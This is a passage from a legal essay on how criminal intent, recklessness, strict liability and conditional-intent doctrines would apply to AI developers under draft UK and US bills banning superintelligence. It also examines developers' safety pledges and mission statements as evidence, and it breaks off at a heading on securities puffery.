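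ControlAI's draft UK bill would partly reverse *R v G* for AI developers, because its recklessness test also covers a failure to give the risk "due consideration". Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who fails to notice a risk is at most negligent, and even negligence requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. The draft requires only that a reasonable person would have acted differently. A developer could therefore face life in prison for a lapse that is not serious enough to be criminal negligence under the Code.

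The draft's test still has some merit. *Caldwell* was unfair mainly because it held children to an adult's standard, whereas the draft compares a developer with a reasonable person who has "the same knowledge, expertise, and resources". After *R v G*, Crosby, a law lecturer at the University of Teesside, argued for a test of roughly this kind, which would take account of a defendant's capacity without reviving *Caldwell*. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can also afford to have someone consider what the run might lead to.

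*Caldwell* also had a well-known gap. It covered people who gave no thought to a risk and people who saw it and went ahead, but not people who considered the matter and wrongly decided that there was no risk. Many AI researchers have thought about superintelligence and sincerely believe that present methods cannot produce it. They would be in that third group if it turned out to be close. They would be innocent under the *R v G* test, but the draft could cover some of them, because a court might decide that the consideration they gave the risk was not "due".

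Even if the test were agreed, the jury would have to settle the experts' disagreement about the size of the risk. Courts can draw on long experience of how fires spread, but no one has experience of superintelligence. The law also sets no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial. Under the Code, the jury considers the nature of the risk as well as its size, so even a 1% chance might be enough if the result could be as bad as campaigners fear. Experts also disagree about how bad it would be.

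The UK draft avoids part of the difficulty by presuming a substantial risk when a developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill, such as hacking. This gives the jury something to measure, but the presumption would also apply to a security firm whose hacking agent was never going to become superintelligent.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February as SB3444, would shield AI developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause. To qualify, a developer must have published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report on the model. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled through either a weapon of mass destruction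 or the model's own conduct. The model's conduct counts only if it would be a crime if a human did it. Some of those crimes require intent, so a court might have to decide what mental state a hypothetical human would have had.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The example developer's run uses exactly 10^26 operations, so it doesn't exceed the first threshold, but it would probably cost more than $100 million.

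The bill does not define "recklessly". In the usual American meaning, recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a company that should have foreseen a disaster but did not would keep its protection, and victims would lose a claim that ordinary negligence law might have given them. The publication requirement partly offsets this, because a company that assesses a risk and publishes the results will struggle to say later that it was unaware of it.

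### The example developer under each standard

The table applies each standard to the example developer. The last row is based on a hypothetical national law that makes it a crime to exceed the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

| Standard | What a prosecutor must prove | The company's likely answer | Harmless people it would catch | Dangerous people it would miss |
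|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company was trying to build superintelligence | The mission is marketing, and the research was for the coding product | A boastful start-up with no chance of success | A company that expects superintelligence as an unwanted by-product |
| Knowledge of the result | The company was practically certain that its work would produce superintelligence | Nobody can know in advance whether a method will work | Very few | Nearly every developer until the last stage of the work |
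| Knowledge of a model's abilities, including wilful blindness | The company knew that its model could automate AI research, or thought so and avoided finding out | It had good reasons not to run the test | A laboratory that considers the test itself dangerous | A company that never looked |
| Recklessness, as in *R v G* | The company was aware of a risk and took it unreasonably | The risk was tiny and the precautions were adequate | A careful laboratory whose jury believes an alarmist expert | A sincere sceptic who is wrong |
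| Recklessness, as in the UK draft | There was a substantial risk, and the company unreasonably ignored it or failed to consider it properly | It considered the risk as carefully as any competent laboratory would | A small team that saw no connection between its work and superintelligence | A company with a thick file of reassuring risk assessments |
| Strict liability for training above 10^24 operations | The run exceeded the limit | The measurement is wrong | A company training a large translation model | A company that reaches superintelligence with less computing power |

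### Punishing without fault

American courts dislike strict liability for serious crimes. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap, believing the military had abandoned them. The trial judge barred him from arguing that he had not meant to steal, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Justice Jackson compared the need for a guilty mind to a child's "But I didn't mean to". The Court held that when Congress bases a statute on an old common-law crime such as theft but leaves out intent, judges should presume that intent is still required. The House of Lords took a similar view in *Sweet v Parsley* (1970) when it cleared a landlady whose student tenants had smoked cannabis without her knowledge.

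*Staples v. United States* (1994) is closer to the problem of dual-purpose research. Police found a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. Staples said it had never fired automatically for him. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun, partly because Americans have long owned ordinary rifles lawfully and partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), by contrast, the Court did not require proof that the owners of hand grenades knew the grenades were unregistered, since anyone who has a grenade should expect it to be regulated.

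Large training runs are more like the rifle. Companies carry them out for ordinary commercial reasons, and an engineer cannot tell from a run's size alone that she may be committing a crime. Campaigners for a ban want the public to think of frontier AI as a grenade. If legislators agreed and required a licence for every run above a certain size, the grenade comparison would become more accurate, because every developer would then know that such runs were regulated.

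In *Gypsum*, the Court worried mainly that strict liability would deter people from lawful conduct. Exchanging price information can make a market more competitive or less, and businesses that feared prison for an honest mistake might stop doing it altogether. The Court also pointed to the penalties, which Congress had recently raised to a maximum of three years in prison. The UK draft's maximum is life, so the same argument applies to it much more strongly.

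There is also a respectable case for strict liability. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of drug sellers without proof that they knew they were selling narcotics. Congress had decided that it was better to risk some injustice to sellers, who could find out what they were selling, than to leave buyers exposed to the danger. The same reasoning lies behind the laws on adulterated food, which the Court distinguished in a footnote to *Gypsum*. It observed that excessive caution by food producers is "entirely consistent with the legislative purpose".

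Supporters of a ban can argue that superintelligence belongs with the food cases, and that the argument for strict liability is even stronger here. A legislature can tighten a weak food law after people fall ill, but if developers lose control of a superintelligent system, there may be no opportunity to prosecute anyone or amend the statute. The risk of an irreversible mistake may justify a good deal of unnecessary caution.

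How much lawful work strict liability deters depends mostly on how clearly the offence is defined. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a nervous company would stop a little below it and lose very little. If the offence were "facilitating superintelligence", the same company might give up whole areas of research, including medical applications and safety work, because nobody could tell it where the offence began. But the acts a statute can define most clearly, such as training runs above a set size, are poor guides to whether anyone is approaching superintelligence.

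*Staples* suggests a compromise in which prosecutors would have to prove that a developer knew the relevant facts, but not that it knew or wanted what would follow from them. This would add little to their burden where the offence is a training run above a fixed size, because a company that has paid for a run knows roughly how large it was. It would also protect an engineer whose managers had lied to her about the run's size. For offences that depend on what a model can do, prosecutors would need evidence of what the company's own tests had found, or of wilful blindness if it had avoided testing.

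Strict liability also gives a company that breaks the law by accident a reason to keep quiet. The UK draft would require ministers to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from disclosing "accidental or unintended" results. Developers would have to show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence.

The Court in *Gypsum* saw less need for strict criminal liability because the government also had civil remedies. The UK draft has an equivalent in the emergency direction, which would let the home secretary order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, whether or not the developer had broken the law. The home secretary would need a reasonable belief that a precursor skill in one of the developer's systems was at or near a level that posed a material risk to national security, and that the order was necessary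 to prevent or limit that risk. The direction would have to name the activity and give the grounds, so a developer that received one could hardly claim that it had not been told about the danger. A developer that carried on without a reasonable excuse could be sent to prison for up to two years.

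## Developers who say they would build superintelligence only if it were safe

A developer might admit that it wants to build superintelligence but deny any guilty purpose, saying it would build the system only if it could make it safe. The example developer comes close to this argument when it promises to stop if it cannot show that its next systems are safe. Lawyers call an intention to do something only if some condition holds "conditional intent". Most of the law on conditional intent comes from cases about robbers, burglars and carjackers, and the conditions on their intent rarely helped their defense.

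### The carjacker's condition

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999). François Holloway and an armed accomplice followed cars until the drivers parked, and the accomplice showed a gun and demanded the keys. According to PastPaperHero's *Holloway v. United States*, the accomplice testified that they meant to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Holloway punched one driver who hesitated. The federal carjacking statute requires an intent to cause death or serious bodily harm, and Holloway argued that he had no such intent because he had hoped the drivers would hand over their keys.

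The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens wrote that an intent to harm the driver if necessary was enough. Most carjackers would rather get the keys without a fight, so the statute would miss nearly all of them if it covered only those who meant to hurt the driver whatever happened. But prosecutors still had to prove a real willingness to harm the driver, and the Court noted that an empty threat or a bluff would not by itself prove it.

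Casemine's *Conditional Intent in Federal Carjacking Statute* explains that Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented because they thought "intent" in ordinary English does not cover conditional plans. Scalia said that if a friend were seriously ill, he would not say he intended to go to the friend's funeral next week. He objected to calling a plan an intent when it depends on an uncertain event that the person hopes will not happen. An AI developer hopes that its safety condition will be met, so even on Scalia's view it probably intends to build superintelligence.

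Thomas pointed out that the federal criminal code, unlike some state codes, has no general definition of intent. The US bill's drafters could avoid the argument by adding a sentence on conditional intent.

### Conditions that remove the harm

Under section 2.02(6) of the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose counts as a purpose "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the offence. The Hawaii Revised Statutes contain nearly the same rule under *Conditional intent* (2015).

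Suppose a man breaks into a shed intending to take a bicycle only if it is the one he lost last year. Theft law protects other people's property, and his condition ensures that he will not take any. If his only condition were that the bicycle had good tyres, he would still intend to steal, because he would be willing to take someone else's.

To apply the rule, a court imagines that the condition has been met and the plan carried out, and then asks whether the harm is still there. If a driver resists Holloway, the driver gets hurt. If the example developer's system proves safe, the company builds a safe superintelligence, and whether that is a harm depends on what the legislature wanted to prevent. A legislature worried only about systems that nobody can control would have nothing left to object to. But if it objected to a company creating superintelligence without the public's consent, the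 condition would change nothing, because the public would still not have agreed. (The Statement on Superintelligence asked for public support as well as scientific agreement on safety.)

Clause 1 of ControlAI's draft of the UK bill gives the main purpose as "the effective prevention of the development" of superintelligent systems in the UK, with no exception for safe ones. The definition in clause 3 doesn't exempt them either, because it depends on the damage a system can do, whether or not it does any. It would cover a system able to defeat the army even if that system reliably obeyed its owner, although many AI researchers would call that a safe superintelligence. The company would fall outside clause 3 only if by "safe" it meant that the system would lack those capabilities, but then it would be promising not to build superintelligence as the draft defines it.

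If a law banned only uncontrollable systems and required proof of purpose, a company that honestly but wrongly believed it could control its system would have a defence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the defendant lacked the required purpose. The defence would be stronger the more confident the company's engineers were, and overconfident engineers are a large part of what campaigners fear. A prosecutor would have to charge recklessness instead.

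### Conditional plans in English law

English courts had trouble with conditional intent in the 1970s. In *R v Husseyn* (1977), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of two men for trying to steal from a bag in a van. It reasoned that a person who means to steal only if he finds something worth stealing does not yet intend to steal. This would let most burglars go free, and the court largely retreated from it two years later.

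The House of Lords considered conditional agreements in *R v Saik* (2006), a case about conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime. Lord Nicholls said that a plan to rob a bank "if the coast is clear" is still a conspiracy to rob. He made an exception for fanciful conditions, saying that someone who agrees to commit an offence if he climbs Mount Everest without oxygen plainly has no intention of committing it.

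If the example developer's directors agreed to build superintelligence once their safety team approved, that condition would be much like the coast being clear. They might have a stronger defense if they had set a condition they thought impossible to meet, such as a mathematical proof that the system could never hurt anyone. But a jury would then question why they had spent so much on computing power if they thought the condition could never be met.

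The *Saik* decision itself would help junior employees more. Saik ran a bureau de change and admitted suspecting that the money he exchanged came from crime. The Lords held that suspicion did not make him a conspirator, because he had to know or intend that the money would be criminal. LCCSA's *R v Abdul Rahman Saik* (2006) records that reasonable grounds for suspicion were enough for the full money-laundering offence but not for conspiracy. LawTeacher's *R v Saik*, updated in March 2026, describes the principle as still good law. An engineer who merely suspected that her employer's next system could defeat the police would therefore not be guilty of conspiring to build superintelligence, though she might be guilty of the draft's reckless offence.

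Courts often have to infer a conditional intent from what people did. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court said that armed bank robbers no doubt hope not to fire their guns, but a jury may infer that they intended to if they met resistance. *Speculative Leap in Inferring Conditional Intent*, an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, criticises the Court of Appeal for taking such an inference too far in a later murder case. The judges had asked whether the defendant conditionally intended to attack "anyone who got in the way", when the law required them to define clearly the crime he meant to assist. A similar objection would apply to a prosecutor who said only that a laboratory would build "something very powerful" if it could.

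A developer that plans to build superintelligence and later abandons the plan is in a different position from one whose plan was conditional from the start. In 2009 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, rejected a defence for conspirators who withdraw. The crime is complete once they agree, and a person who could escape conviction just by withdrawing would have less reason to cooperate with the authorities. Directors who agreed to build superintelligence and then cancelled the project on safety grounds would still be guilty of conspiracy.

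### Whether any intention is unconditional

*Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, a 2017 article in the Cambridge Law Journal, argues that all intentions about future conduct are conditional, whether or not the conditions are stated, and that courts go wrong when they treat conditional intent as a special problem. It gives the example of a woman who intends to rob a shop but would not do it if she found police surrounding it. On this view, a developer that says it would stop if its system were dangerous has told a court very little about its intent, because its plan has other conditions too, such as having enough money to continue.

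Other writers think that conditions should count for more. In *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, Katyal (1996) criticised the *Model Penal Code* for treating a conditional purpose like an unconditional one. This criticism has some merit, since a person who would act only in unlikely circumstances is less dangerous than one who would act in any. The American legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler argued in 1997 that offences of preparation are better understood in terms of the risk a person knowingly creates. On this view, a safety condition would help a developer only as far as it lowered the risk the developer believed it was creating.

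The most useful account of conditional intent for a prosecutor comes from contract law. *A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass 2009) describes a café owner who agrees to buy the shop next door but intends to go through with it only if she gets a loan. She would also back out if a Starbucks opened across the street, but she assumes none will. Klass calls the loan a foreground condition because the owner treats it as an open question and plans for both outcomes. The Starbucks is a background condition, which she leaves out of her plans.

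A company that treated safety as an open question would also plan for failure. It would avoid promising customers a release date and would keep enough money to survive a pause. If it made every commitment on the assumption that its system would be safe, safety would be only a background condition, like the absence of an earthquake or bankruptcy. This evidence would help a court decide how seriously the company took its own condition, but it would not settle whether the company was guilty. *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea* (Yaffe, 2004) applies the same theory of planning to criminal law but, according to Klass, draws the line for liability elsewhere.

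Klass also separates "if" from "only if". A man who will swim only on an empty stomach has not necessarily decided to swim. Similarly, a company that says it will build superintelligence *only if* it is safe has not strictly said that it will build it if that condition is met. A prosecutor would need other evidence that the company intends to do so, such as the example developer's mission and roadmap.

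### What developers have promised

Safe Superintelligence Inc., co-founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced in June 2024 that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. It planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ...". The announcement included no test of whether safety was ahead and no procedure for stopping if it wasn't.

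Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that the company would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". This condition is stronger because it applies during development and potential danger is enough to trigger it. But it was a remark in an interview, and Microsoft would itself decide whether a system had that potential.

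OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". A company could follow this rule and still break either bill by developing such a system without deploying it. OpenAI's promise to "halt further development", which Sanders's office quoted, does apply to development. However, in the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

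In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its promise of a unilateral pause, arguing that the world could be less safe if careful developers stopped and others carried on.

That is a serious argument, and dropping a promise to stop does not prove that a company plans to build something dangerous. But it changes the legal position, because a company that would stop for safety reasons only if its rivals also stopped would, in some circumstances, go ahead with a system it considered unsafe. Those circumstances depend on how other people behave, as Holloway's violence did, and they do not remove the harm.

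It also matters who decides whether the condition has been met. Klass calculates the chance that someone will carry out a conditional plan by multiplying the chance that the condition holds by the chance that the person then follows through. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would build 90% of the systems that passed its safety review. If half of all systems passed, the chance that it would build any given one would be 45%. If 98% passed, the chance would be 88%, and the condition would hardly restrain the company. A board that stands to make a fortune from a favourable review has a reason to want an easy one. The condition would be far more convincing if outside reviewers had a veto and applied a threshold set before the results came in.

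The company must also be able to stop. A court could ask who has the authority to halt a training run, whether that person has ever used it, and what would happen to the data centre contracts. If nobody at the example developer could answer, the court would have less reason to believe that the company would keep its promise.

The bigger difficulty for the company is that its promise covers only the last stage of the work. The company is already training large models and trying to build its automated researcher, without waiting for proof that superintelligence would be safe. Under the UK draft, work on automating AI research can be an offence in itself, and the company intends to do that work now, whatever it later decides about superintelligence.

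### Safety promises under clause 7(3)

Under clause 7(3) of the UK draft, good intentions and voluntary safety commitments are not a defence to the intentional offence. The example developer's promise to stop is a voluntary safety commitment.

But clause 7(3) only limits defences, and the prosecutor would still have to prove the aim behind the work. If the company had obeyed a written rule to stop training well before a model could threaten the police or the army, it could offer the rule as evidence that it never aimed to build such a system. The clause probably would not keep that evidence from the jury. A promise to build such a system and keep it under control would not help, because the company would be admitting the aim.

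A safety promise could help or hurt a company charged with recklessness. The court would have to consider any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". If the company set a threshold for stopping and carried on after crossing it, prosecutors could use that threshold against it. They would have less evidence against a company that never set one. Since precautions count at sentencing, a developer that had stopped might receive a lighter penalty than one that had only promised to.

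## Mission statements and other public declarations

A prosecutor investigating whether a company aims to build superintelligence could start with its website. Several large AI developers have announced that goal. But "superintelligence" may mean something different in a mission statement than in a statute, and a company can publish a mission for reasons that have little to do with its research, such as marketing.

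### What the companies have written

Safe Superintelligence made the plainest statement, calling safe superintelligence its "entire product roadmap" in its founding notice. It therefore cannot say, as the example developer can, that its research was for a coding product. Hetzner (2024) wrote that the founders chose the company's name to reflect its purpose.

OpenAI's stated goal has changed. The Charter it adopted in 2018, which was still on its website in June 2026, commits it to building AGI and never mentions superintelligence. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that the company knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He could not easily claim that he meant any capable AI, because he had distinguished superintelligence from AGI. A month earlier, according to Time, he had also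 described "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he predicted that "we are almost certain to build superintelligence" within a decade. His language was milder in April 2026. In *Our principles* (2026), he gave the goal as spreading "truly general AI" widely, and mentioned superintelligence only to warn against a few companies controlling it.

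Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, has almost the same slogan as the example developer. He explained the term only through its uses, such as helping people create things and be better friends. He also reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", which might interest a prosecutor more than the slogan, given the US bill's list of precursors.

In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that went from general intelligence to autonomous action and then to systems that improve themselves, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, an English summary of the speech, describes the end point as "a system surpassing human intelligence".

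Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman was the most careful about definitions. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he defined superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks, then said his team was instead building "humanist superintelligence", which would have limited autonomy and "tend towards the domain specific". One of his examples is a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a set of difficult medical cases, while doctors solved about 20%. Neither bill's definition of superintelligence would cover a system that was superhuman only at diagnosis.

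| Speaker and date | Words | Is the term defined? | Match with the bills' definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | AGI only | Close to the US bill's first definition |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | No | US bill's first definition, if the word has its usual meaning |
| Altman, January 2025 | "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence" | No | Same |
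| Meta, July 2025 | "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | No, only examples of uses | Unclear |
| Wu of Alibaba, September 2025 | "a system surpassing human intelligence" (summary by Geopolitechs) | Briefly | US bill's first definition |
| Suleyman, November 2025 | "working towards Humanist Superintelligence" | Yes | Probably neither |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | "almost certain to build superintelligence" | No | US bill's first definition, if the word has its usual meaning |
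| Altman, April 2026 | "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" | No | Unclear |

None of these companies has announced that it wants a system able to defeat the police or disempower humanity, so their statements don't prove an aim that fits clause 3 of the UK draft or the US bill's second definition. The US bill's first definition, a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, is much easier to match. OpenAI's Charter may match it without using the word "superintelligence", because it defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

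OpenAI has also used other definitions of AGI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define it as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system might earn that much by selling advertising, without being generally smarter than humans. A court would have to work out what the term meant in each document.

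The word "superintelligence" hardly matters for the UK draft's offence of automating AI research. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that "AI doing AI research" will determine the pace of progress within a few years, which sounds like the draft's accelerant. But the company also wants systems that "iterate alongside us", which leaves room for the human approvals that would take the work outside the offence.

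### How a company's words become evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statements don't count as hearsay when its opponent offers them. This includes statements by anyone the party authorised to speak on the subject, and statements employees make about matters within their jobs while they hold them. The statement doesn't have to be reliable, or to have been against the speaker's interests at the time. A company has little basis for objecting that it couldn't cross-examine the speaker when the statement is its own.

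Altman's January 2025 post would therefore be admissible against OpenAI even though he published it on his personal blog, because he was writing about the company he ran. The rule probably extends to more casual remarks. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI can confidently build AGI* quotes a post in which Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he missed doing research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". He may have been joking, which would affect the post's weight but not its admissibility.

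In a case against one engineer, Altman's words would not be the defendant's own. A prosecutor could try to introduce them under Rule 803(3), which admits a speaker's statements about his own current intentions or plans. They might help prove the project's purpose, but the prosecutor would need other evidence of the engineer's own state of mind.

When a prosecutor quotes part of a document, Rule 106 also lets the defendant require the introduction of any other part that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. For example, Suleyman wrote near the end of his essay, "It's the superintelligence I want to build." A prosecutor who read out only that sentence would leave out pages about the limits on what he wants to build.

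In England, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 defines a confession to include any statement "wholly or partly adverse" to the person who made it. But in *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords held that a statement that was harmless when made does not become a confession just because it damages the speaker at trial. A mission statement published while superintelligence was legal might well have been harmless when made, and so not a confession. The prosecutor could probably rely instead on an old rule, which Parliament preserved in 2003, that admits people's statements of their own intentions.

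The First Amendment protects American companies from punishment for publishing a mission statement, but it does not stop a jury from seeing it. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), Todd Mitchell had urged a group of young black men and boys to attack a white boy, who spent four days in a coma. State law raised the maximum sentence from two years to seven if an attacker chose the victim because of race, and Mitchell's words helped prove that he had. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, holding that prosecutors may use speech to prove motive or intent.

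Training a model is ordinarily lawful, whereas beating a child, as in *Mitchell*, is a crime whatever the motive. *Haupt v. United States* (1947), an older case that the Court relied on in *Mitchell*, is closer to AI research in this respect. Haupt sheltered his son, a German saboteur, and helped him buy a car and seek work at a factory that made parts for bombsights. A father might do all of this out of affection. To show that Haupt had done it to help Germany, prosecutors used conversations from long before the indictment in which he had expressed sympathy for Hitler. The Court allowed this evidence but said judges must examine such remarks carefully, in case they are only lawful opinions.

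The warning also applies to AI executives, who publish many opinions about the future. An essay arguing that superintelligence would be good for humanity is weak evidence that its author is building it. Altman's sentence about turning "our aim" to superintelligence is stronger evidence because it describes his own company's plans.

### Slogans, job advertisements and forecasts

Even a statement about a company's own plans may be mostly branding. In July 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) asked why Zuckerberg's pitch on Instagram felt so underwhelming given the sums involved. Meta may have attached a grand word to better assistants and smart glasses, or it may really have been pursuing superintelligence and described it in terms that would appeal to Instagram users. The pitch fits both explanations, and unlike a prospectus, it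 carries little legal risk for exaggeration.

The word "superintelligence" also attracts recruits. *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) puts the mission statement above a list of the areas in which Microsoft is hiring. Safe Superintelligence offers applicants the chance to do their "life's work". A recruiting slogan is somewhat better evidence of intent than one aimed at customers, because recruits will expect to work on what they were promised, and a company that gave them only advertising software to write would probably lose them. A defendant could still say that this is how companies talk to talented people with several job offers.

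A founder's hopes may also poorly describe the company's current work. Altman admitted that when OpenAI started, "we had no idea we would have to build a product company". By January 2025 it had more than 300 million weekly users, and many of its employees were presumably working on things those users wanted, so the mission would be weak evidence of what any particular team was doing.

Altman's statement that "we are almost certain to build superintelligence" is weaker proof of purpose than the January post, because a person can forecast something without trying to bring it about, and "we" could mean OpenAI or humanity. It may be more useful to a prosecutor who has to prove recklessness, since a chief executive who has publicly called superintelligence almost certain will struggle to claim that he was unaware of the risk. The wording also resembles the *Model Penal Code*'s test for knowledge,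 which is practical certainty, but a forecast about ten years of work does not show that he was certain what any one project would produce.

Executives sometimes tone down their own claims. Two weeks after his January 2025 post, Altman tried to calm online rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025). This bears on how close he thought the company was to AGI, but does not suggest he had given up the aim.

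### Repetition, detail and money

Prosecutors will be tempted to count every quotation as separate evidence, which overstates the case when the quotations repeat one another. Suppose, as in the invented figures for the example developer's mission statement, that a company pursuing superintelligence is three times as likely to make a given statement as one that is not. Starting from even odds, five such statements would raise the odds to 3^5, or 243 to 1, if they were independent. But a marketing department that has settled on a slogan will put it in every speech, so the fifth repetition adds almost nothing to the first.

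Repetition is stronger evidence of intent when the speaker gives details that a slogan would not need. Wu set out his three stages again at a conference in Wuzhen about six weeks after the first speech, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025). In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the blogger afraw (2025) called the first speech a "remarkable departure" from the cautious way Chinese technology companies usually talk. Such statements are stronger evidence of a company's intent in a country where few ordinary companies make them than in Silicon Valley, where talk of superintelligence is common.

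Wu also backed the roadmap with money. Alibaba was carrying out a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure, and TechNode reported that its cloud division expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. These plans make the speech harder to dismiss as empty talk. But Alibaba rents out computing power, and it would need more data centres even if its customers wanted only chatbots. Spending on the last stage of the roadmap, systems that improve themselves, would be much better evidence that Alibaba intends to build superintelligence.

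### After the White House adopted the word

Since September 2026, using the word "superintelligence" has been much weaker evidence of an intent to build it in the United States. On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. In *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, Walker (2026) pointed out that the term already referred to intelligence beyond human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump intended that meaning.

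A week later, Trump signed an executive order making the change (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Until then, "SI" would cover the same technology that US law already calls AI (Constantin, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, 2026). Musk said SpaceXAI would be renamed SpaceXSI but gave no date. He also described SpaceX as a superintelligence company.

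Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, began calling data centres "superintelligence factories". When he said "AI" at the White House, he corrected himself and promised, "I am going to get good at this." *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that some AI companies' representatives planned to say "SI" when dealing with the federal government, while others doubted that it would catch on elsewhere. *Tech Leaders Kiss the Ring and Refuse to Call It "AI"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that technology leaders were still using the new term at the end of October.

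The date of a statement could therefore determine how strong it is as evidence. If the example developer adopted the slogan "superintelligence for everyone" in October 2026, it could say it was following the president's vocabulary, and a prosecutor would find that hard to disprove. If it adopted the slogan in 2025, it would need another explanation.

### Statements made before a ban

Older statements have a different weakness because the aim they describe was lawful at the time. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal when they did them. A prosecutor could still use an old statement to help prove a later intent, as in *Haupt*, but would have to show that the developer still had the same aim after the law changed. Under clause 10 of ControlAI's draft, a person who continues a forbidden activity commits the offence again each day, so the prosecutor would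 have to prove the mental state for a time after the ban took effect.

A ban would give every company a strong reason to change its plans, and some would. If the example developer moved its automated-researcher team to other work and rewrote the roadmap, its old slogan would be weak evidence of what it now intends. But if the same team kept working toward the same milestones, the slogan would still be good evidence of what those milestones were for.

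The prosecutor might also point out that the mission was still on the company's website after the ban. That would be weak evidence alone, because companies often forget to update old pages. Deleting the page would prove little either way, since lawyers would probably advise both honest and dishonest companies to delete it.

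## What developers tell investors

A company that exaggerates to customers or job applicants usually risks little more than embarrassment. If it deceives investors, they can sue it for their losses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US markets, can seek penalties. A developer therefore has more reason to be truthful when it tells investors that it is building superintelligence than when it says so on its website. But the law often allows companies to be vague or hopeful about the future, so the value of such a statement as evidence depends on the rules that applied to it.

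### When an untrue aim is fraud

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. It covers a private start-up's pitch deck as well as a listed company's annual report. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size, so even a small chance of building superintelligence could be material. Whoever brings the case must also prove that the speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless.

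Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter. It applies to the registration statement, including the prospectus, that a company files before it sells shares to the public. The company is liable to buyers for a material falsehood in the statement even if it made an honest mistake.

A company's aim is a fact that it can misstate. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), directors raised money by saying in a prospectus that they would spend it on buildings, horses and vans, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen held that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2001 against Wharf, a Hong Kong company that had sold a business partner an option to buy shares while secretly intending not to honour it. So if the example developer told investors it was raising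 money to build superintelligence but only ever meant to sell a coding product, they might well have a claim.

### Puffery and the safe harbour

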